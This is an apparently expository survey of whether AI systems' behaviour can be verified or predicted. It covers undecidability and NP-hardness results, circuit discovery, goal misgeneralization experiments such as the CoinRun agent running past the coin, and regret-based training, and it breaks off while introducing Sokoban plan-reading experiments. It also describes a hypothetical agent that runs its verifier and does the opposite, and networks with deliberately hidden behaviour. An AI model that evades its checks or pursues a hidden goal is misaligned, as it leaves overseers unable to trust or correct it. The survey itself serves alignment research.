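Developers know every weight of a network they train, and they can run it to find out what it does with a particular input. But they would also like to know whether any input could make it do something harmful. No method can answer such questions for every program. A method exists for neural networks, but it can take too long to be useful.

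### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. Rice's theorem extends his result to every property that depends only on a program's inputs and outputs, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the theorem does not cover properties of the program's description, such as having at most 100 internal states.

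Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply Rice's theorem to AI in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They assume there is already a judge, a program that decides whether an output is acceptable for a given input. They call an AI system aligned if the judge accepts its output for every input. Some programs meet this condition and others don't, so the theorem implies that no verifier can decide for every program whether it is aligned.

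No verifier can tell, for every possible agent, whether it will reach the coin in the corridor. Given any program X, we can build an agent that first runs X to the end and then walks to the coin. This agent reaches the coin if X finishes and never moves if X runs forever. A verifier that could tell whether the agent reaches the coin could therefore also tell whether X finishes, and Turing proved that no program can do that for every X.

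Melo and colleagues also describe a program that contains a copy of the verifier. In the corridor, such an agent would run the verifier on its own code and then do the opposite of what the verifier predicts. It would walk away from the coin if the verdict were "aligned" and to the coin if the verdict were "misaligned", so the verifier would be wrong either way.

Even a perfect verifier of this kind would give no information about an agent's goal, because an agent counts as aligned here if its outputs are acceptable, whatever it is trying to achieve.

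### Building systems that can be checked

Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that works for every program, but many individual programs are easy to check. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that humans cannot fully control advanced AI but accepts that current tools can verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

An ordinary network is easier to check than an arbitrary program because it performs a fixed number of simple operations on each input, so it always finishes. If the input has L bits, developers could in principle run the network on all 2^L possible inputs and show each output to the judge. Such a network cannot be the agent that contradicts its verifier, because the verifier has to run the network many times, and the network cannot fit all those runs into its own fixed number of operations.

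Melo and colleagues conclude that developers should build only systems they can check. One way is to start from components with proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. Another is to add a filter that runs the judge on each output and replaces any unacceptable output with a safe one. In the corridor, a filter could replace every move away from the coin with a move toward it. An agent whose network always chose "right" would then reach the coin every time. Its developers could prove this from the filter alone, without learning anything about the network's goal.

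The filter works only as well as the judge. Melo and colleagues call defining the judge the main practical difficulty, and nobody has a reliable one for everything a language model might write. The word "resolve" in their title also overstates the result. A procedure exists for checking the alignment of any system that always halts, but the system may fail the check, or the check may take too long.

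Running a network in a loop creates a further problem, which Melo and colleagues describe in a preprint of the same work, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). A language model might never produce the token that ends its answer, so developers cap the length of each answer. But an agent program can call the model any number of times, and a judge that examines one answer at a time does not evaluate the whole sequence. It might approve a thousand small payments that together empty an account. Melo and colleagues propose limiting the agent's total number of steps.

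Gumbau Mezquita objects that all of this certifies only one fixed system. If the system can rewrite its own code, developers also need to know whether the next version will be safe, and by Rice's theorem no general procedure can determine this in advance. He concludes that only a system whose behavior has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. This is correct for arbitrary changes, but developers could allow a change only after the new version had passed the same check as the old one. Gumbau Mezquita says such restrictions sacrifice generality, speed or certainty. That seems fair, though many developers would accept a slower system that they can check.

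*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* makes a stronger claim, arguing from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. A single program can have undecidable behaviour if it can run every other program and has unlimited memory and time. No physical computer has either, so these theorems do not show that a real system's next action is unpredictable.

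### The cost of checking every input

The real obstacle for networks is cost. The table shows how long a machine that checks a billion inputs per second would need.

| Input | Bits | Possible inputs | Time to check all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares of the agent and the coin | 6 | 64 | under a microsecond |
| Black-and-white image, 5 × 6 pixels | 30 | 1.1 billion | about a second |
| Black-and-white image, 6 × 10 pixels | 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
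| Black-and-white image, 10 × 10 pixels | 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |

Each extra bit doubles the time, and a single photograph from a car's camera has millions of bits.

Many networks divide their possible inputs into regions, and the output follows a single linear formula within each region, so a checker can take a shortcut and go through the regions instead of the inputs. But no shortcut is likely to be fast for every network. Sälzer and Lange (2022) prove in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* that deciding whether any permitted input leads to a given kind of output is NP-hard, even for networks with one hidden layer and very simple weights.

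Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have efficient algorithms. NP is the class in which anyone can efficiently check a proposed solution, even if finding one is difficult. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has an efficient algorithm, which is equivalent to P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

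Deciding whether a network ever produces a particular output can be NP-hard, because neurons can act as logic gates. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, subtracts 1, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. It outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". Other neurons can compute "or" and "not", so a network can represent any logical formula. Deciding whether such a network ever outputs 1 means deciding whether its formula can be true, which is the satisfiability problem and is NP-hard.

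### Finding the neurons behind a behavior

To explain a network, researchers often look for a circuit, a small set of its neurons that produces some behavior. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analyze how hard it is to find circuits in multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that are also components of large language models.

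One task is to find a circuit, no larger than a given size, that produces the same output as the whole network for one particular input. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard by turning a known hard problem into a network. Suppose the problem is to determine whether a party has three guests who all know each other. The network has an input neuron, a neuron for each guest, a neuron for each pair of guests who know each other, and an output neuron. A pair's neuron fires only if both guests' neurons fire, and the output neuron fires only if at least three pair neurons fire.

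If the whole network fires, a circuit of eight neurons can do the same only if three guests all know each other. The eight are the input, the output, and the neurons representing the three guests and their three pairs. A method that always found small circuits efficiently could therefore be used to find groups of mutual acquaintances efficiently. Trying every group of three is easy, but there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose twenty guests from a thousand, which is too many to try.

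Finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output is just as hard. Adolfi and colleagues prove that, under the usual assumptions, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding even a circuit close to the smallest.

Finding a small circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit may require comparing the two on every input. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some published circuits match a network on a test dataset but not elsewhere. In the corridor, a circuit that reproduced every move from training could leave out neurons that matter only when the coin is on the left, and so wrongly suggest that the agent ignores the coin.

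Some tasks can be done efficiently, such as finding neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another, for example to images with the coin on the left but not to images with it on the right. An efficient algorithm can also find a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output for one input and contains at least one neuron necessary for doing so, though it may contain many unnecessary ones. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a popular automated method, which removes components one at a time if the behavior hardly changes, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits.

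### What worst-case hardness means for trained networks

If P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can solve an NP-hard problem for every network, but one may still solve it for most of the networks that people train. The party network was designed to be difficult, and training may rarely produce anything like it. Satisfiability is also NP-hard, yet engineers routinely use software that solves very large practical instances. Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating some circuit problems into satisfiability problems to use this software.

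They say trained networks may have some structure that makes circuits easy to find, but that the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often disagree or find circuits that do not match the network. Newer methods are fast, though. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents one whose running time grows with roughly the square of the number of network locations it examines. Unless P = NP, a method this fast cannot find the smallest matching circuit in every network, but it may find useful circuits in many. Despite the worst-case hardness, researchers have predicted what some small agents will do by reading plans from their activations.

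The worst case matters more if someone has a reason to make a network hard to check. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a network's creator can sometimes hide behavior in it that no efficient test will find. Yampolskiy argues that safety research should focus on the worst case anyway, because humanity may get only one chance to control a superintelligent system.

### Which assumptions the results rest on

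| Result | Assumption |
|---|---|
| No procedure decides for every program whether it is aligned | No unproved assumption, but programs have unlimited memory and time |
| No efficient algorithm finds the smallest circuit, or decides which outputs are possible, for every network | P ≠ NP |
| Limiting the number of layers does not make small circuits easy to find | FPT ≠ W[1] |
| Finding k mutual acquaintances takes nearly as long as trying every group of k | Exponential Time Hypothesis, refuted in October 2026 |

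The assumption FPT ≠ W[1] concerns problems like the one about the party. With n guests, the number of steps needed to try every group of k grows roughly as n^k. The assumption implies that no algorithm can keep this growth to the same power of n, such as n³, for every k.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a stronger assumption about 3-SAT, a version of satisfiability in which the formula combines conditions on three variables each. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, where c is some constant above 0. OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time, as Fortnow (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, depends on n mainly through the factor

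2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

The ratio of the exponent to n approaches zero as n grows, which the hypothesis had ruled out. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation, found by an internal Claude model.

Hardness results that assumed the hypothesis have lost that support, although Fortnow notes that their conclusions may still be true. The hypothesis was also an important reason to believe that FPT ≠ W[1], because it implied the lower bound in the last row of the table. The results about networks with few layers depend on FPT ≠ W[1], which is still an open conjecture, but there is now less reason to believe it. The NP-hardness results are unaffected, since P versus NP remains unsolved.

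The new algorithm is unlikely to make networks easier to check. If the constant hidden by the big-O notation were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent for a million variables would still be about 970,000. Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, predicts that no version of it will beat the method that practical solvers use. The usual way of turning a network into a 3-SAT formula also adds variables for every neuron, so the new algorithm could take longer than trying every input.

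### What the weights leave out

An agent's behavior also depends on what it encounters. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* describes a network N that controls a system P with two equations:

uₖ = N(xₖ₋₁)

xₖ = P(xₖ₋₁, uₖ)

The network N chooses an action uₖ from the current state xₖ₋₁, and P determines the next state from that state and the action. The weights specify N but not P. In the corridor, P is the rule that each move shifts the agent by one square unless a wall blocks it. A network that always goes right ends in square 5 of this corridor and in square 9 of a longer one. For a language model that browses the web, P includes other people and their computers, and nobody can write down how all of them will respond. Reading the medical system's weights could establish what it has learned about blood pressure, which records of its behaviour could not, but it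 could not establish which patients will arrive.

The loop between a network and its environment can even reintroduce the halting problem. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* mentions an earlier proof that uses a simple decision tree in place of the network. The tree and its environment can imitate a two-counter machine, an abstract computer that can carry out any computation. Each decision takes a limited time, but no general procedure can determine whether the loop will ever reach a given state. Limiting the number of steps removes this problem too, but checking can still require a lot of computation.

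### Predicting who will win without predicting the moves

Anyone with a copy of a chess program can find its next move by running it, but they can't predict every move unaided if the program plays much better than they do. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the predicted moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have foreseen all its moves.

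Someone who cannot predict a strong chess player's moves can still foresee that the player will usually win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, discusses this kind of prediction in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He believes that Kasparov is a better player than a certain grandmaster, Mr. G, but he is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves. In any position, he would guess the same move for both, the best one he could find. His belief that Kasparov is better consists in predicting that Kasparov will win. He can predict this because he knows what Kasparov is trying to achieve and trusts him to be good at it. Similarly, a passenger in an unfamiliar city may not know which way a friend will turn at each junction, yet be sure that they will reach the airport.

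*Vingean uncertainty* adds an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each move, a human opponent writes down how likely Deep Blue would be to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. The opponent makes the same predictions about both programs' next moves but should expect to do much better against RandomBlue, whose surprising moves are probably blunders. A surprising move by Deep Blue probably rests on something the opponent missed.

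In these examples, an observer who knows the player's goal can predict the outcome without knowing the policy. This is the reverse of inferring a goal from a known policy. The prediction is reliable only if the observer is right about both the goal and the player's ability. If Kasparov had secretly agreed to lose, Yudkowsky would have predicted the wrong result, and he might not have noticed anything odd in the moves until the position was hopeless.

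Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had designed the way it chose its moves. Developers who train a network by reinforcement learning choose only the reward, and several learned goals may fit that reward equally well. They need separate evidence of which goal the network learned before they can use that goal to predict outcomes.

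## Experiments in which the learned goal differs from the intended one

Moving the coin in the corridor tests an agent's goal by changing something that was constant during training. Langosco and colleagues were the first to run such tests explicitly on neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, and their results are still the standard illustration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses one of them to explain how a model can learn the wrong thing from its training.

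### The agent that runs past the coin

The best-known of these experiments, on which the corridor is based, uses CoinRun, a platform game that generates many different levels. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns a reward of 10. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, as in the corridor, and next to a wall. The agent saw only the pixels on the screen. The levels varied too much for it to succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves, so it had to become good at the game.

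Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. An observer could have predicted its moves perfectly in thousands of training levels without seeing any sign that it would run past the coin.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes. To measure how often this happens, the experimenters made the coin invisible. The agent missed visible coins less often than invisible ones, so seeing the coin had some influence. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, and their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not it could see the coin.

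The agent might have been running to the right or to the wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right. This suggests that it was just heading right, although the *International AI Safety Report* describes it as heading for the coin's original location.

The training algorithm jointly trains an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its present position. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall and did not discernibly change when a coin was visible. So although both components learned from the same reward, the actor learned to go right and the critic learned to value the wall. A researcher who took the critic's estimates as the agent's goal would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop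 at the wall.

Varying the coin's position in training largely fixed the problem. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent went for it far more often in the test levels, and more variety helped further. Shah and colleagues found that scattering the coin over only the last fifth of each training level was enough for their agent to collect coins anywhere.

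### Corners, keys and colors

In another game, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. Langosco and colleagues always put the cheese in the upper right corner during training, and the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Spreading the cheese over a region around the corner helped, but the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports a similar failure in a decision-tree agent, which had learned only to follow the wall and avoid lava.

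A third game rewards the agent for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the picture of its own keys in the corner of the screen. The agent had learned to pursue keys for their own sake, although it was rewarded only for opening chests.

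In the last of these experiments, the agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Neither choice is obviously correct, because the agent had the wrong goal only if the designers wanted it to find lines rather than yellow things.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) tested whether such networks favor color over shape by training over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze. The first agent also preferred the yellow gem to the red line. But when the red line was replaced with a green one, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem. These agents differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a network's starting weights and, here, which training levels it sees.

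Their explanation is that a computer stores an image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and the green. An agent that learned to find the yellow line in the red channel can hardly see a green line, so it goes to the gem. An agent that learned to use the green channel can see both objects and tends to choose the line. This explanation is incomplete, since whether an agent preferred green lines to red ones accounted for only a little over half of the variation in how strongly it preferred the gem to the red line.

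Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to find a white line, again changing only the seed. Only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. A developer who tested a few dozen agents from the same training procedure would probably not have seen this behavior. So even with a complete description of the procedure, a developer may be able to predict only what most of the resulting agents will do.

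### Separating a wrong goal from lost skill

To test whether an agent that fails in a new situation has kept its skill, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ through the environment. One treats it as an agent pursuing some reward function R, and the other as a device d, a policy that follows fixed rules without aiming at anything:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over reward functions

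p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over devices

Here η is how plausible each reward function or device seemed beforehand. A policy counts as goal-directed if, on average, the agent explanation fits its paths better than the device explanation does.

They calculated both probabilities in a small grid world where each possible goal was to reach a particular square. In the table, a smaller number means a better explanation.

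| What the policy does | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal, which has not moved | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the goal's old position after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck when it starts somewhere new | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method correctly identifies the policy that lost its skill. It classifies the policies with the right and wrong goals the same way, so only their rewards distinguish them. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the researchers' definition of goal misgeneralization requires low reward without specifying what counts as low. The calculation also quickly becomes impossible in larger environments, and researchers have to decide in advance how plausible each goal is.

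Shah and colleagues use a looser test that does not depend on reinforcement learning. They say a model is capable of a task if a little further tuning would make it do the task well, and that it has a goal if its behavior amounts to doing some task well without further tuning. The model does not have to represent the goal internally.

### An agent that follows a bad guide

In one example from Shah and colleagues, an agent moved through a three-dimensional world with obstacles and colored spheres. It had to visit the spheres in an order it did not know at first, and it earned a positive reward for each correct sphere and a negative reward for each incorrect one. During training it sometimes had a partner, a simple program that visited the spheres in the right order. The agent learned to follow its partner and to remember the order after the partner disappeared.

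Shah and colleagues then gave the agent a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed this partner, collecting repeated penalties, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. This loss of skill lowered its score much less than following the wrong partner did.

The training rewards were correct and the agent could see its rewards, so it had the information it needed to realize that its partner was unreliable. But during training, following the partner had always led to the right sphere, so the agent had not learned to stop when penalties appeared. The agent was also trained separately to predict the partner's position, which may have made following easier to learn. This case is better evidence than the coin experiment because the researchers found the failure in an existing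 agent and had not designed its training to produce it.

An agent can also create the new situation itself. In a grid world with apples, shields and monsters, the agent received a reward for each apple and a penalty for each collision with a monster. Shields gave no reward, but each one destroyed the next monster that hit the agent. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present, and then let it run for 200 steps. It destroyed the monsters, which made further shields useless, but it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced the grid without monsters and behaved almost exactly like one trained on episodes of 200 steps.

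The first agent's goal was somewhere between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters", and it still collected some apples. A mixed goal like this is probably more typical than a complete switch from the intended goal to a different one.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Variety in training helps, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent can still keep a proxy goal if the levels that distinguish the proxy from the true goal are rare enough. They scale all returns to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that training finds some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If the share of distinguishing levels in training is at most ε, one of the policies that training might find pursues the proxy in every level.

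The theorem holds because an agent that pursues the proxy loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in the distinguishing levels, so its average loss in training is at most ε. After training, the loss can be large. In the corridor, always going right loses almost nothing if the coin is rarely on the left in training, but it loses 0.81 on average if the coin is in square 1 in 90% of later episodes. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but does not estimate how likely it is.

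They propose a different training objective, minimax expected regret. An adversary chooses the mix of levels Λ in which the current policy has the most regret, and training looks for the policy that minimizes this worst case:

minimize over π: max over Λ of E[regret of π in a level drawn from Λ]

If the agent always went right, the adversary would put the coin in square 2 every time, for a regret of 1. These episodes would therefore not be rare in training. An agent that sees where the coin is can have zero regret in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. If training reduces worst-case regret to at most ε, the agent's regret is at most ε in any mix of levels, including the one it meets after training. This holds for every proxy goal, even those nobody has thought of. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy whose regret stays this low under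 every change in the mix of levels must nearly minimize worst-case regret.

An adversary that minimized the agent's return instead would not work as well, because it could choose mazes with no route to the cheese. Every policy gets a return of 0 in those mazes, so the agent learns nothing about which goal to pursue.

The guarantee covers only levels the adversary can create, and it assumes the reward is correct in all of them. It is also weaker if the agent cannot see everything relevant about the level, because then even the best policy may have some regret.

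### How well the adversaries worked

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas with a mouse in three kinds of maze. The cheese was usually in the top left corner in the first and on a dish in the second. The third was a version of the game with keys and chests. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, the mouse pursued the proxy in the first and third mazes until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the intended goal. About 1% was enough in the second maze, and 2% had been enough in CoinRun, so the percentage needed varies between environments.

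They compared this with two adversaries. One kept a collection of levels in which the agent seemed to have high regret and trained on them repeatedly. The other also made small random changes to those levels to look for more like them. Both adversaries stopped the mouse from going to the corner when only 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere.

To measure regret, an adversary needs the best possible return in each level. In one version of the experiment, a separate program calculated this by solving the maze. With these calculated returns, the adversary that changed levels worked well in all three mazes, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals. In the other version, the adversary used the highest return the agent had earned in that level, which is usually all that developers could know.

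This estimate failed badly in the game with keys and chests. The distinguishing levels had many keys and few chests, and the agent rarely earned the best possible return in them by chance. Its highest recorded return there was therefore low, which made its estimated regret small, so the adversary passed over these levels. The more flexible adversary did worse than ordinary training.

The adversaries also did poorly when distinguishing levels seldom or never came up. In the main experiments, the changes to levels could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed such changes, the adversary could prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal even if the original training set had no distinguishing levels. Someone still had to choose which changes to allow, such as moving the cheese.

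### Predicting the goal from the training history

Several goals can fit an agent's training, and none of these experiments shows which one the agent will learn. A forum post, *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, suggests that agents tend to learn the simplest goal that works, because more settings of a network's weights would produce it. For example, "go to the end" is simpler than "pick up the coin and go to the end". A commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things might matter more.

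Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object in an eight-by-eight maze. The object was red, blue or black and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring. Some agents learned to find one object, and others learned to find one and then a second. Some mazes also contained a distractor object that earned no reward. In all, they report 190 different training pipelines, or sequences of training stages, and 298 agents.

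They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, if either. They added green and two new shapes, which gave 24 objects and 276 pairs, and ran every agent 100 times on each pair.

Nothing in training had told the agents how to choose between two unfamiliar objects, so they might have chosen erratically. To check, Brown and Young tested whether each agent chose like a Boltzmann-rational one, with a fixed score for each object:

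P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

For example, if an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, it should choose A over C 88% of the time. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would not fit any set of scores. Scores calculated from three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would favor in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. The agents' preferences were therefore largely coherent, even in situations quite unlike their training.

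Shape usually mattered more than color. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. For example, an agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects. One exception was an agent trained on red diamonds, which strongly preferred red objects to diamonds. The contrast with the agents that chose the yellow gem suggests that whether color or shape matters more depends on the network and on how the objects look to it.

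Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained to find blue diamonds and then red crosses still favored blue objects and diamonds, although neither earned a reward in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to favor that feature more strongly and learned less about the new one, because seeking the shared feature already worked well enough. For example, an agent trained on red diamonds and then red crosses strongly favored red, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained only on red crosses.

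### How latent policy gradients work

Brown and Young built a simple model of this process, which they call latent policy gradients. It predicts the agent's choices from a list of the goals and distractors in each training stage, without using the agent's network.

The model describes an agent by ten numbers, w, one for each feature. (There are four colors and six shapes.) An object is a list φ with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each it lacks. Its value to the agent is

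v = φ · Sw

S is a table of how strongly each of the ten numbers affects the value of each feature. The chance that the agent goes to a lone object rather than to nothing is σ(v) = e^v / (1 + e^v). Training on a goal *g* changes w in small steps proportional to

(1 − τv_g) · σ(v_g) · (1 − σ(v_g)) · Sᵀφ_g

The last factor gives the direction of the change, which stays the same throughout a stage without distractors. The first factor shrinks to zero when the goal's value reaches 1/τ, so the change stops there. Here τ represents how imperfectly the agents pursue their goals.

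All the settings of w that give the goal a value of 1/τ form a flat surface, and the change in w goes straight toward it by the shortest route. Mathematicians call this a projection. If each stage runs to the end, it changes the value of any object or feature *x* by

(1/τ − v_g) · K(x, g) / K(g, g)

where K(x, g) = φ_x · SSᵀφ_g measures how similar *x* and *g* are to the network.

We can use the fitted numbers to calculate what happens to an agent that trains on red diamonds and then on red crosses. The fitted τ is 0.698, so 1/τ is 1.43. The similarity of red to itself is 4.516, of diamond to itself 3.500 and of red to diamond 0.352. A red diamond's similarity to itself is therefore 4.516 + 3.500 + 2 × 0.352 = 8.72, and the similarity of red to a red diamond is 4.516 + 0.352 = 4.868. If all values start at 0, training on red diamonds gives red a value of 1.43 × 4.868 / 8.72 = 0.80. The same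 calculation gives 0.63 for diamond and −0.20 for cross.

A red cross already has a value of 0.60, from 0.80 for red and −0.20 for cross. The second stage only has to add the missing 0.83, which red and cross share. Cross gains 0.56 and ends at 0.36. An agent that starts with red crosses has to add the full 1.43, so cross ends much higher.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
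|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamonds only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red crosses only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |

The last two agents give a red cross the same total value, 1.43, so the model predicts that they will behave identically in mazes that contain only a red cross. When the choice is between a blue cross and a blue diamond, the model predicts that the agent trained only on red crosses will choose the cross in 73% of the episodes in which it reaches either object, compared with 44% for the other agent. Knowing what the agents learned before their final training stage reveals this difference, but watching them during that stage would not.

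This calculation is slightly simpler than the full model, which starts the agents with a mild aversion to all objects and simulates 100 small steps per stage. The model resembles an old theory of how animals learn associations. That theory predicts blocking, in which an animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a sound that accompanies the light.

### How well the predictions hold up

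The model's 57 parameters are the 55 entries in S, τ and the starting value of w. All 298 agents share them, and each agent's network has 4.8 million weights of its own. Brown and Young tested the model on pipelines they had not used to fit it, including some of a different kind. The table shows the average error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction.

| Test | Random guessing | Only the last stage | All stages, ignoring order | Full model |
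|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a held-out quarter of pipelines | 0.368 | 0.207 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fitted to one-stage training, tested on two-stage | 0.378 | 0.264 | 0.202 | 0.185 |
| Fitted without distractors, tested with them | 0.366 | 0.190 | 0.158 | 0.154 |

A model given only the last stage of an agent's training does much worse, so the earlier stages matter too. The order of the stages matters much less, though it does make a difference when two goals share a feature. Brown and Young acknowledge that their model may not fully capture this effect.

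The errors are still substantial. The full model has an error of 0.151 on the data used for fitting. Fitting a separate value for every feature directly to each agent's choices reduces the error to 0.125, and fitting a separate value for every object reduces it to 0.092. Part of the remaining error therefore comes from treating an object's value as the sum of the values of its color and shape. The full model correctly predicts the favored object in 88% of pairs with a clear preference, or 79% after excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object.

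Brown and Young trained each agent with one random seed. They argue that the many similar pipelines serve much the same purpose as repeated runs, which is reasonable for estimating average effects. But their model makes the same prediction for every seed, so it could not have predicted the one unusual agent that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found among 512. They also used one network design, one training algorithm and at most two training stages, while developers train language models in many more stages and on far more varied tasks.

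### Choosing which features to vary

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that results like these may not carry over to advanced AI, because many of the examples depend on very simple systems and broad training leaves less room for goals to go wrong. For example, any current language model could explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests is a mistake.

Variety in training reduced the problem in nearly all of these experiments, which supports the point about broad training. The point about explanation is weaker, because a model may be able to explain the intended goal without pursuing it. The agent with the bad guide kept following it even though the agent could see its own penalties. Shah and colleagues also found a small failure of this kind in Gopher, an early language model. They showed it ten examples in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before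 doing a sum. When they then asked for 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples do not show how often goals go wrong in practice.

The experimenters could expose these goals because they already suspected what to change. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin because they had fixed its position during training. Brown and Young built their objects from colors and shapes, then tested those same features. If some agents had also favored objects in certain parts of the maze, their model could not have represented that preference, because it had only one number per color and shape. The model also needed test results from many similar agents before it could predict a new agent's behavior.

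Shah and colleagues consider it a core difficulty to anticipate which kinds of variety matter, because many features of the world stay fixed during any training run. They imagine an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to arrange Alice's meetings with friends, which were always in restaurants. It might learn to book restaurants rather than arrange whatever Alice prefers, and nobody would have thought to test how it would behave in a pandemic.

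Some features are hard to vary even when a tester has thought of them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent that learns from labels that are always correct. The agent might learn to give the correct label or the label a human engineer would give, and these are the same throughout training. To find out which it learned, the tester needs cases the engineer would get wrong and another way to know the right answers.

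## Experiments that predict actions by reading plans

Some agents plan before they move. A tester who cannot vary every feature of such an agent's surroundings might instead try to read its plan, and may then be able to predict several moves in advance. Most experiments of this kind use the puzzle game Sokoban.

In Sokoban, the player moves one square at a time around walls and has to push boxes, usually four, onto the same number of target squares. The player can push a box but not pull it, so a box in a corner stays there. One careless push can make a level unsolvable long before the player notices, so looking ahead helps.

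### Explicit and implicit planning

Chung and colleagues trained four agents on Sokoban and then tried to predict what each would do next. For every agent, a separate predictor network received the current board and the agent's latest move. In some runs it also received part of the agent's inner state.

| Agent | How it chooses a move | Inner state given to the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | simulates moves in a learned world model, following a search procedure that its designers wrote | the line of moves it simulated most often |
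| Thinker | simulates moves in a learned world model, and learns for itself how to search | all the lines it simulated |
| DRC | passes the board through a network with a memory, several times per move | the contents of that memory after each pass |
| IMPALA | passes the board through an ordinary network once | the activations of one late layer |

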